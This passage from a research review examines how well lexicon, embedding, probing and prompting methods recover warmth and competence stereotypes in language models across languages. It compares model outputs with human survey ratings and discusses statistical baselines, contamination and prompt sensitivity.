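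Probability scores are also hard to interpret because a model can assign a higher probability to the same group for a trait and for its opposite. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026) found this for 17 to 30 percent of the stereotypes they tested in English, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B assigned "good at math" a higher probability after "girls" than after "boys", by 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, but the difference for "bad at math" was larger, at 0.48. Subtracting the first difference from the second leaves a preference of 0.15 for the usual stereotype that boys are better at math. Cao and colleagues entered each trait separately for mT5, so a group name that made nearly any adjective more likely would have raised that group's scores for both "warm" and "cold". Subtracting the scores for opposite traits before comparing languages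 would have removed this effect.

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) split the internal activity of three models into many small features and switched off those associated with stereotyped answers, one at a time. In tests covering English, Spanish and Dutch, only 6 to 18 percent of the features tested had effects that counted as independent of language. The tests measured agreement with specific stereotypes, not warmth or competence, but they suggest that a model can give the same stereotyped answer in two languages partly through different features. Removing a stereotype in English might therefore leave it in place in Spanish.

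### Languages with and without a human map

A quadrant test needs human ratings of the same groups, ideally from people who speak the prompt's language. Such ratings exist for many languages besides English. *Ambivalent stereotypes link to peace, conflict, and inequality across 38 nations*, by Durante, Fiske and colleagues, covers 49 samples and 4,344 people. The table lists the benchmarks for some of the languages that researchers have studied.

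| Language | Human ratings of warmth and competence | Limits as a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41 social groups on the mainland, 27 in Hong Kong | Students only; none of the 34 regions |
| Japanese | 21 social groups | 83 students, published in 2009 |
| Korean | 23 social groups | 91 students, published in 2009 |
| Russian | 60 ethnic groups | Doesn't cover groups such as rich or elderly people |
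| German | Social groups and, separately, immigrant groups | Two different sets of groups |
| Hindi | None in Hindi; one Indian sample | Warmth items had low reliability (0.49) |

The second set of German ratings comes from *Warmth and competence stereotypes about immigrant groups in Germany*. The Polish ratings by Żuk and colleagues cover the warmth of adjectives and nouns, not of groups, so they can't be used to place groups in quadrants.

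The lack of good survey data is most serious for Hindi, the language in which Cao and colleagues found the most leakage. Their own Hindi survey is inadequate because it has few ratings per group and its traits cover status better than competence. Without a better survey, researchers can detect that a model's Hindi answers resemble American or Chinese opinion, but they can't say in which quadrant Hindi speakers would place a group.

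Researchers could already test this properly in Chinese by asking a chat model, in Chinese, to rate all 41 groups on the ten traits that Ji and colleagues used, and then comparing the quadrants directly. Poor people, welfare recipients and migrant workers would be the most informative cases, because a model that had learned the American placements would probably rate them as cold.

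## How well lexicon and prompting methods measure stereotype content

Most studies apply one method to one list of groups, so when two studies disagree, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the method, the groups or the people surveyed. *How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) reduces this problem by comparing several kinds of text with survey ratings of the same ten occupations.

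### The same groups in ratings, adjectives, sentences and tweets

The ratings came from Nicolas, Bai and Fiske's research on spontaneous stereotypes. Respondents first described a group in their own words, then rated how society sees it on six dimensions: sociability, morality, ability, assertiveness, status and beliefs. About 57 people rated each group.

Fraser and colleagues compared the ratings with four kinds of text. The first was the respondents' own descriptions, which were mostly adjectives. The others were about 55 StereoSet sentences per group, about 81 statements per group from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and tweets from 2022 containing phrases like "nurses are". They started with nearly 119,000 tweets per group and kept about 2,800, mainly those with an adjective after "are".

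They scored the text with their sentence projection method, using six axes instead of two. The seed words were the survey's trait words and their opposites, so the sociability axis ran from "unfriendly" and "antisocial" to "friendly" and "sociable". They tuned the method on dictionary words rather than on the survey ratings, so the tuning couldn't inflate the method's agreement with people.

The table shows how far apart people placed the occupations, converted back to the original 1-to-5 scale, and how well the text reproduced their order.

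| Dimension | Lowest and highest rated | Gap in points | Rank correlation of text with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Politicians, farmers | 2.4 | Above 0.5 for every kind of text |
| Status | Farmers, CEOs | 2.3 | Above 0.5 for every kind of text |
| Ability | Politicians, engineers | 1.9 | Higher than for assertiveness, except in StereoSet |
| Beliefs | Scientists, farmers | 1.6 | Moderate |
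| Sociability | Lawyers, nurses | 1.3 | 0.56 for ChatGPT, 0.43 for StereoSet, negative for Twitter |
| Assertiveness | Farmers, CEOs | 0.8 | 0.53 for adjectives |

Text agreed best with the ratings on morality and status, where people also saw the largest differences between occupations, and the two are probably related. On sociability, seven of the ten occupations fell within about half a point of one another, so a small error could change their order. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, the models' ratings likewise varied more between Chinese regions on competence traits than on warmth traits, and the models agreed with one another more about competence. A low correlation for warmth may therefore mean only that the groups on the list are about equally warm.

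The negative correlation for Twitter has other causes too. People who tweet about nurses aren't usually trying to state a stereotype. During the pandemic, many wrote that nurses were frustrated and tired, and the method scored this as low sociability. Sarcasm raised the sociability score for accountants, whom one user called "super fun haha".

On the adjectives, projection mostly agreed with the ratings better than counting dictionary words did. Assertiveness was the exception. People rated farmers the least assertive of the ten occupations, but projection ranked them second highest. Fraser and colleagues suggest that people took "assertive" to mean pushy when they rated farmers, yet described them as "hard-working" and "strong", which lie towards the assertive end of the axis. The same people supplied both the ratings and the adjectives, so a difference between samples can't explain the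 mismatch. The rating isn't obviously the better measure, since hard work helps people act on their intentions at least as much as pushiness does.

Ratings can also miss differences that appear in text. When researchers asked respondents which rated trait best fitted what they had meant by a word, the most common answer was "No Match". Text can omit stereotypes too. The offensive stereotype that bankers are Jewish appeared in StereoSet and on Twitter, but not in ChatGPT's statements. A method can therefore reproduce the ratings well and still miss the most harmful part of a stereotype.

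### What a match is worth

With four quadrants, it is tempting to treat 25 percent as the score for guessing. But this is right only if the groups are spread evenly, and they rarely are. In the 2021 embedding test, Fraser and colleagues expected these placements:

| Expected quadrant | Number of names |
|---|---|
| Warm and competent | 3 |
| Warm and incompetent | 5 |
| Cold and competent | 11 |
| Cold and incompetent | 6 |

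That makes 25 names, although the paper gives the total as 24. Someone who always guessed "cold and competent" would be right about 45 percent of the time. The method's score of 67 percent is only about 40 percent of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The names also aren't fully independent tests, because mathematicians, physicists, chemists and engineers all have the same expected quadrant, based on earlier research on scientists.

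The baseline was probably higher in the 2022 test of whole sentences, which dropped three African nationalities and moved "researcher" to the cold and competent quadrant. If the other expectations stayed the same, that quadrant held 12 of the 22 groups, so guessing it for every group would be right 55 percent of the time. The projection method did clearly better than that, at 82 percent, while word counting did worse, at 45 percent.

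The same check affects how to interpret the results for the chat models that Jeoung and colleagues tested. If the quadrants are divided at the average ratings, people placed 6 of the 17 groups outside the middle cluster in the competent but cold quadrant. GPT-3.5 matched people's quadrant for 6 of the 17, the same number as a program that called every group competent but cold. Bard rated 15 of these groups and matched people on 13, far more than the 6 that the program would have matched.

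Some lists can't be used to test whether a method puts groups in the right quadrant. The ten occupations above all score higher than the midpoint on competence, taken as the average of ability and assertiveness, and six of them also do on warmth. A method that called every occupation warm and competent would be right 60 percent of the time.

Rank correlations need a similar check, because short lists can easily line up by luck. With seven groups, as in the study by Ostrow and Lopez, rho must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level in a two-sided test. The formula then allows the squared rank differences to add up to at most 12:

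1 − (6 × 12)/(7 × 48) = 0.786

Moving one group three places is enough to reach the limit of 12 on the sum of squared rank differences, since that group contributes 9 and the three groups it passes contribute 1 each. Even a correlation of 0.79 leaves the true strength of the relation very uncertain, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97.

The correlation needed for significance falls as the number of groups rises, from about 0.65 for 10 groups to 0.40 for 25 and 0.34 for 34. ChatGPT's correlations of 0.56 for sociability and 0.53 for assertiveness are not significant on their own, and the moderate correlations for warmth that Ostrow and Lopez report probably aren't either. Seven groups are too few to tell from these results whether the models failed.

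### Published surveys in the training data

A chat model might place rich people correctly because it learned from novels, news and arguments online, or because it learned from papers about the SCM, which often use rich people as the example of a competent but cold group. The second would be a form of data contamination, where the answers to a test are in the model's training data.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for contamination with four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, morality and antisocial traits. They hid the most important word in each item and asked the models to supply it. The models were right 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 79 percent. They also asked the models to recreate items from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The recreated items had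 an average similarity to the real ones of 0.31, about the same as a short definition of the trait (0.32), but GPT-5 reached 0.56.

Other results are weaker evidence of memorisation. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at naming the trait that an item measures, and the best ones could also choose answers that produced a requested score. But a person who had never seen the questionnaire could often do both just by understanding the items.

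Han and colleagues didn't test SCM surveys, where memorising the questions matters less because anyone can see that "friendly" is about warmth. It would be a bigger problem if a model had memorised the groups' results, which researchers could check by asking it to reproduce the published cluster means.

The best existing test for memorisation uses groups that earlier surveys left out. Four of the seven groups in the study by Ostrow and Lopez (lesbians and bisexual, heterosexual and nonbinary people) were missing from the surveys it built on. The researchers tested the models in August 2024, too early for their own human ratings to be in the training data. Memorised survey results therefore can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reproduced the main human pattern. But with only four new groups, a random ordering would match the human one perfectly one time in 24.

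Contamination also can't explain results from embeddings trained only on text written before 2002, when the SCM paper appeared. However, human ratings from the same period are hard to find.

Invented groups would avoid the problem. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models allocate tasks to artificial groups that did not really differ. The models came to give different groups different tasks, and their allocations were less fair than those of human participants. Models can therefore develop a bias that no survey could have taught them, although this experiment didn't test warmth and competence. To test those, researchers could repeat the study of an invented immigrant group described in the W. W. Norton chapter, using a chat model. They would vary the group's reputation for cooperation and its economic success,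 then see whether the model's ratings of warmth and competence change as people's did.

### General positivity

A method's scores could correlate highly with human ratings of both warmth and competence even if the method measures only whether a group is liked. Suppose warmth and competence correlate at r across groups, and a method gives each group a single score, the sum of its standardized warmth and competence. That score will correlate with each dimension at √((1 + r)/2), which is 0.84 if r is 0.4, roughly the figure for the American survey of 2002.

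The problem is serious because warmth and competence go together in ordinary writing too. In the sentences that Ayesh and colleagues collected, human ratings of competence correlated at 0.67 with trust and 0.68 with sociability, and all three correlated at 0.61 to 0.73 with how positive the sentence was. A rough calculation suggests that controlling for positivity would reduce the correlation between competence and trust to about 0.42, so positivity explains much of the overlap but not all. People gave opposite signs on different dimensions to only 159 of the 1,633 sentence-target pairs, so fewer than one in ten pairs are the kind most useful for testing a method.

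A better test compares each of a model's scores with both human dimensions, as Nicolas and Caliskan did. ChatGPT's word lists passed, and SBERT's largely did not.

Evidence also comes from inside models. When Deas and McKeown applied their probes to real messages, the warmth and competence scores had a weak negative correlation. The two labels (warm or cold, competent or incompetent) matched only 38 to 40 percent of the time, counting warm with competent and cold with incompetent as matches. If the probes had only learned to detect pleasant messages, the labels would have matched far more often. However, the scores measured impressions of individual writers, not of social groups.

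A low or negative correlation between warmth and competence scores doesn't always show that the text distinguishes the two. As the example of overlapping axes showed, projecting text onto coordinates can also lower the correlation. The six axes of Fraser and colleagues had an average absolute correlation of only 0.13, but they also used coordinates, so some of that independence may come from the formula. Placing elderly people and rich people in their opposite mixed quadrants is still the most convincing reply to the positivity objection.

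### Human benchmarks that age

Many comparisons with chat models use human ratings that are two decades old. When a model's ratings differ from these, as they might for housewives, the model may be wrong or may have learned from more recent text.

Running a new survey only partly aligns the dates of the survey responses and the models' training text. Ostrow and Lopez note that heavy political coverage in summer 2024 may have influenced what their respondents thought society believed about sexual and gender minorities. A model averages over text written across many years, so it can differ from a survey conducted in the same month.

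Comparing a model with several surveys from different years would be more informative. Groups whose position changed between surveys could show which period's stereotypes the model most resembles, while groups that stayed in the same quadrant are better for testing whether the method works. New surveys would also need better scales, because repeating the same questions would not fix the problems Friehs and colleagues found.

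### Seed words and prompt wording

Small choices by the researcher can change how warm or competent a group appears. Fraser and colleagues first asked ChatGPT for words people use to describe a group and for commonly held stereotypes about it. The stereotype prompt produced mostly negative statements, so they added a third prompt asking what many North Americans believe about the group. Without the third prompt, the occupations would probably have appeared colder or less competent.

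The type of task also affects the results. Gemini's preference for warmth or competence terms for nonbinary, bisexual and heterosexual people changed between Ostrow and Lopez's selection and keyword tasks. Human answers can vary in the same way. People leaned slightly towards warmth for gay men when rating traits and slightly towards competence when choosing a single term. Some instability is therefore normal in measuring stereotypes, not unique to chat models.

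Each seed word has more influence when the list is short. Fraser and colleagues used only two adjectives at each end of an axis, so each supplied half of the average. This kept the axes close to the survey questions but made the results sensitive to unusual readings of single words. The longer lists in the 2021 test used dozens of words, so the results depended less on any one of them, but the lists no longer matched the survey questions.

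Researchers can repeat the analysis with several reasonable prompts or seed lists and report how much the placements change. They should choose the prompts or lists before looking at the human ratings, because otherwise they may keep the ones that happen to agree with people and overstate the match. Large differences can remain after such changes, as they did when Ostrow and Lopez switched to better-validated traits.

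### Even-handed answers and biased associations

A model that gives every group similar ratings may still treat the groups differently. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to decide between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 percent of the time.

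They then asked eight chat models to pair words with groups. In one prompt, a model had to write either "boy" or "girl" after each of 14 school subjects. The bias score is the share of one group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype. GPT-4 gave each group seven subjects. Five of the girls' subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the boys' were in science and mathematics, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across all eight models, the researchers found significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

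The models also made biased choices between people. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to suggest that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. It was less biased when the researchers asked about one person at a time. It answered yes to women studying science 91 percent of the time and to women studying the humanities 100 percent of the time.

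GPT-4's decisions tended to be more biased when its word associations were stronger. An increase of 1 in the bias score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones. The decisions also closely mirrored the word pairs, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, which makes a strong relation more likely than in ordinary use.

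These results are a good reason not to treat equal ratings as proof that a model has no stereotypes. They matter less for prompts that ask how society sees a group, because those prompts ask for a stereotype and most models give one. The word test also can't show how strong a preference is, and neither can the choices between candidates from different Chinese regions.

It is best to use both kinds of question. For example, researchers could ask a chat model to rate rich people and elderly people separately, then have it divide warm, cold, competent and incompetent words between the two groups. Bai and colleagues didn't measure warmth and competence as such, but their method would need little change to do so. Agreement between the two tests would be stronger evidence than either result alone.

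### What each method can establish

Methods that examine a model's internal representations are also inconclusive. Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's word associations with those in separate OpenAI embeddings, since GPT-4's own vectors weren't available. The two correlated at only 0.36 across prompts, but at 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. Vectors may therefore reflect broad patterns reasonably well but predict particular answers poorly.

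Information can also be easy to read from a layer that has little effect on the model's output. Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained probes to distinguish stereotyped answers from correct ones in three models. The probes worked best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence on the output peaked in the final layer, 36 to 53 percent of the network's depth later. Finding warmth with a probe in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that warmth determines the model's answer.

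The table compares the methods on the three levels of recovery.

| Method | Single words | Order of groups | Quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting dictionary words in text | Needs separate human ratings, because the dictionary supplies the answers | Yes, for groups as the text describes them | Yes, but the cutoff depends on the list and formula |
| Projecting descriptions of groups | Yes | Yes, for the stereotypes of whoever wrote the descriptions | Yes, for the writers' stereotypes and not the embedding's |
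| Projecting group names in static embeddings | Yes, with the same axes | Yes, for associations in the training text | Weakly, because overlapping axes can change the quadrant |
| Reading vectors inside language models | Yes, after centring or with trained probes | Possible, but few studies have compared many groups with human ratings | Weakly, because the cutoff depends on what researchers average over |
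| Comparing probabilities of trait words | Rarely tested | Yes, though agreement with people has been weak | Possible, if researchers subtract the scores for opposite traits |
| Rating prompts | Takes the meaning of the traits for granted | Yes, given enough groups | Yes, with a cutoff chosen in advance; may show only knowledge of public opinion |
| Open-ended prompts | Depends on the dictionary that scores the words | Yes, for both direction and representativeness | Yes, but politeness and the choice of dictionary can shift groups |
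| Forced choices between groups | Not a test of word meaning | Yes, including preferences that ratings may hide | No, because the choices show only which group comes out higher |
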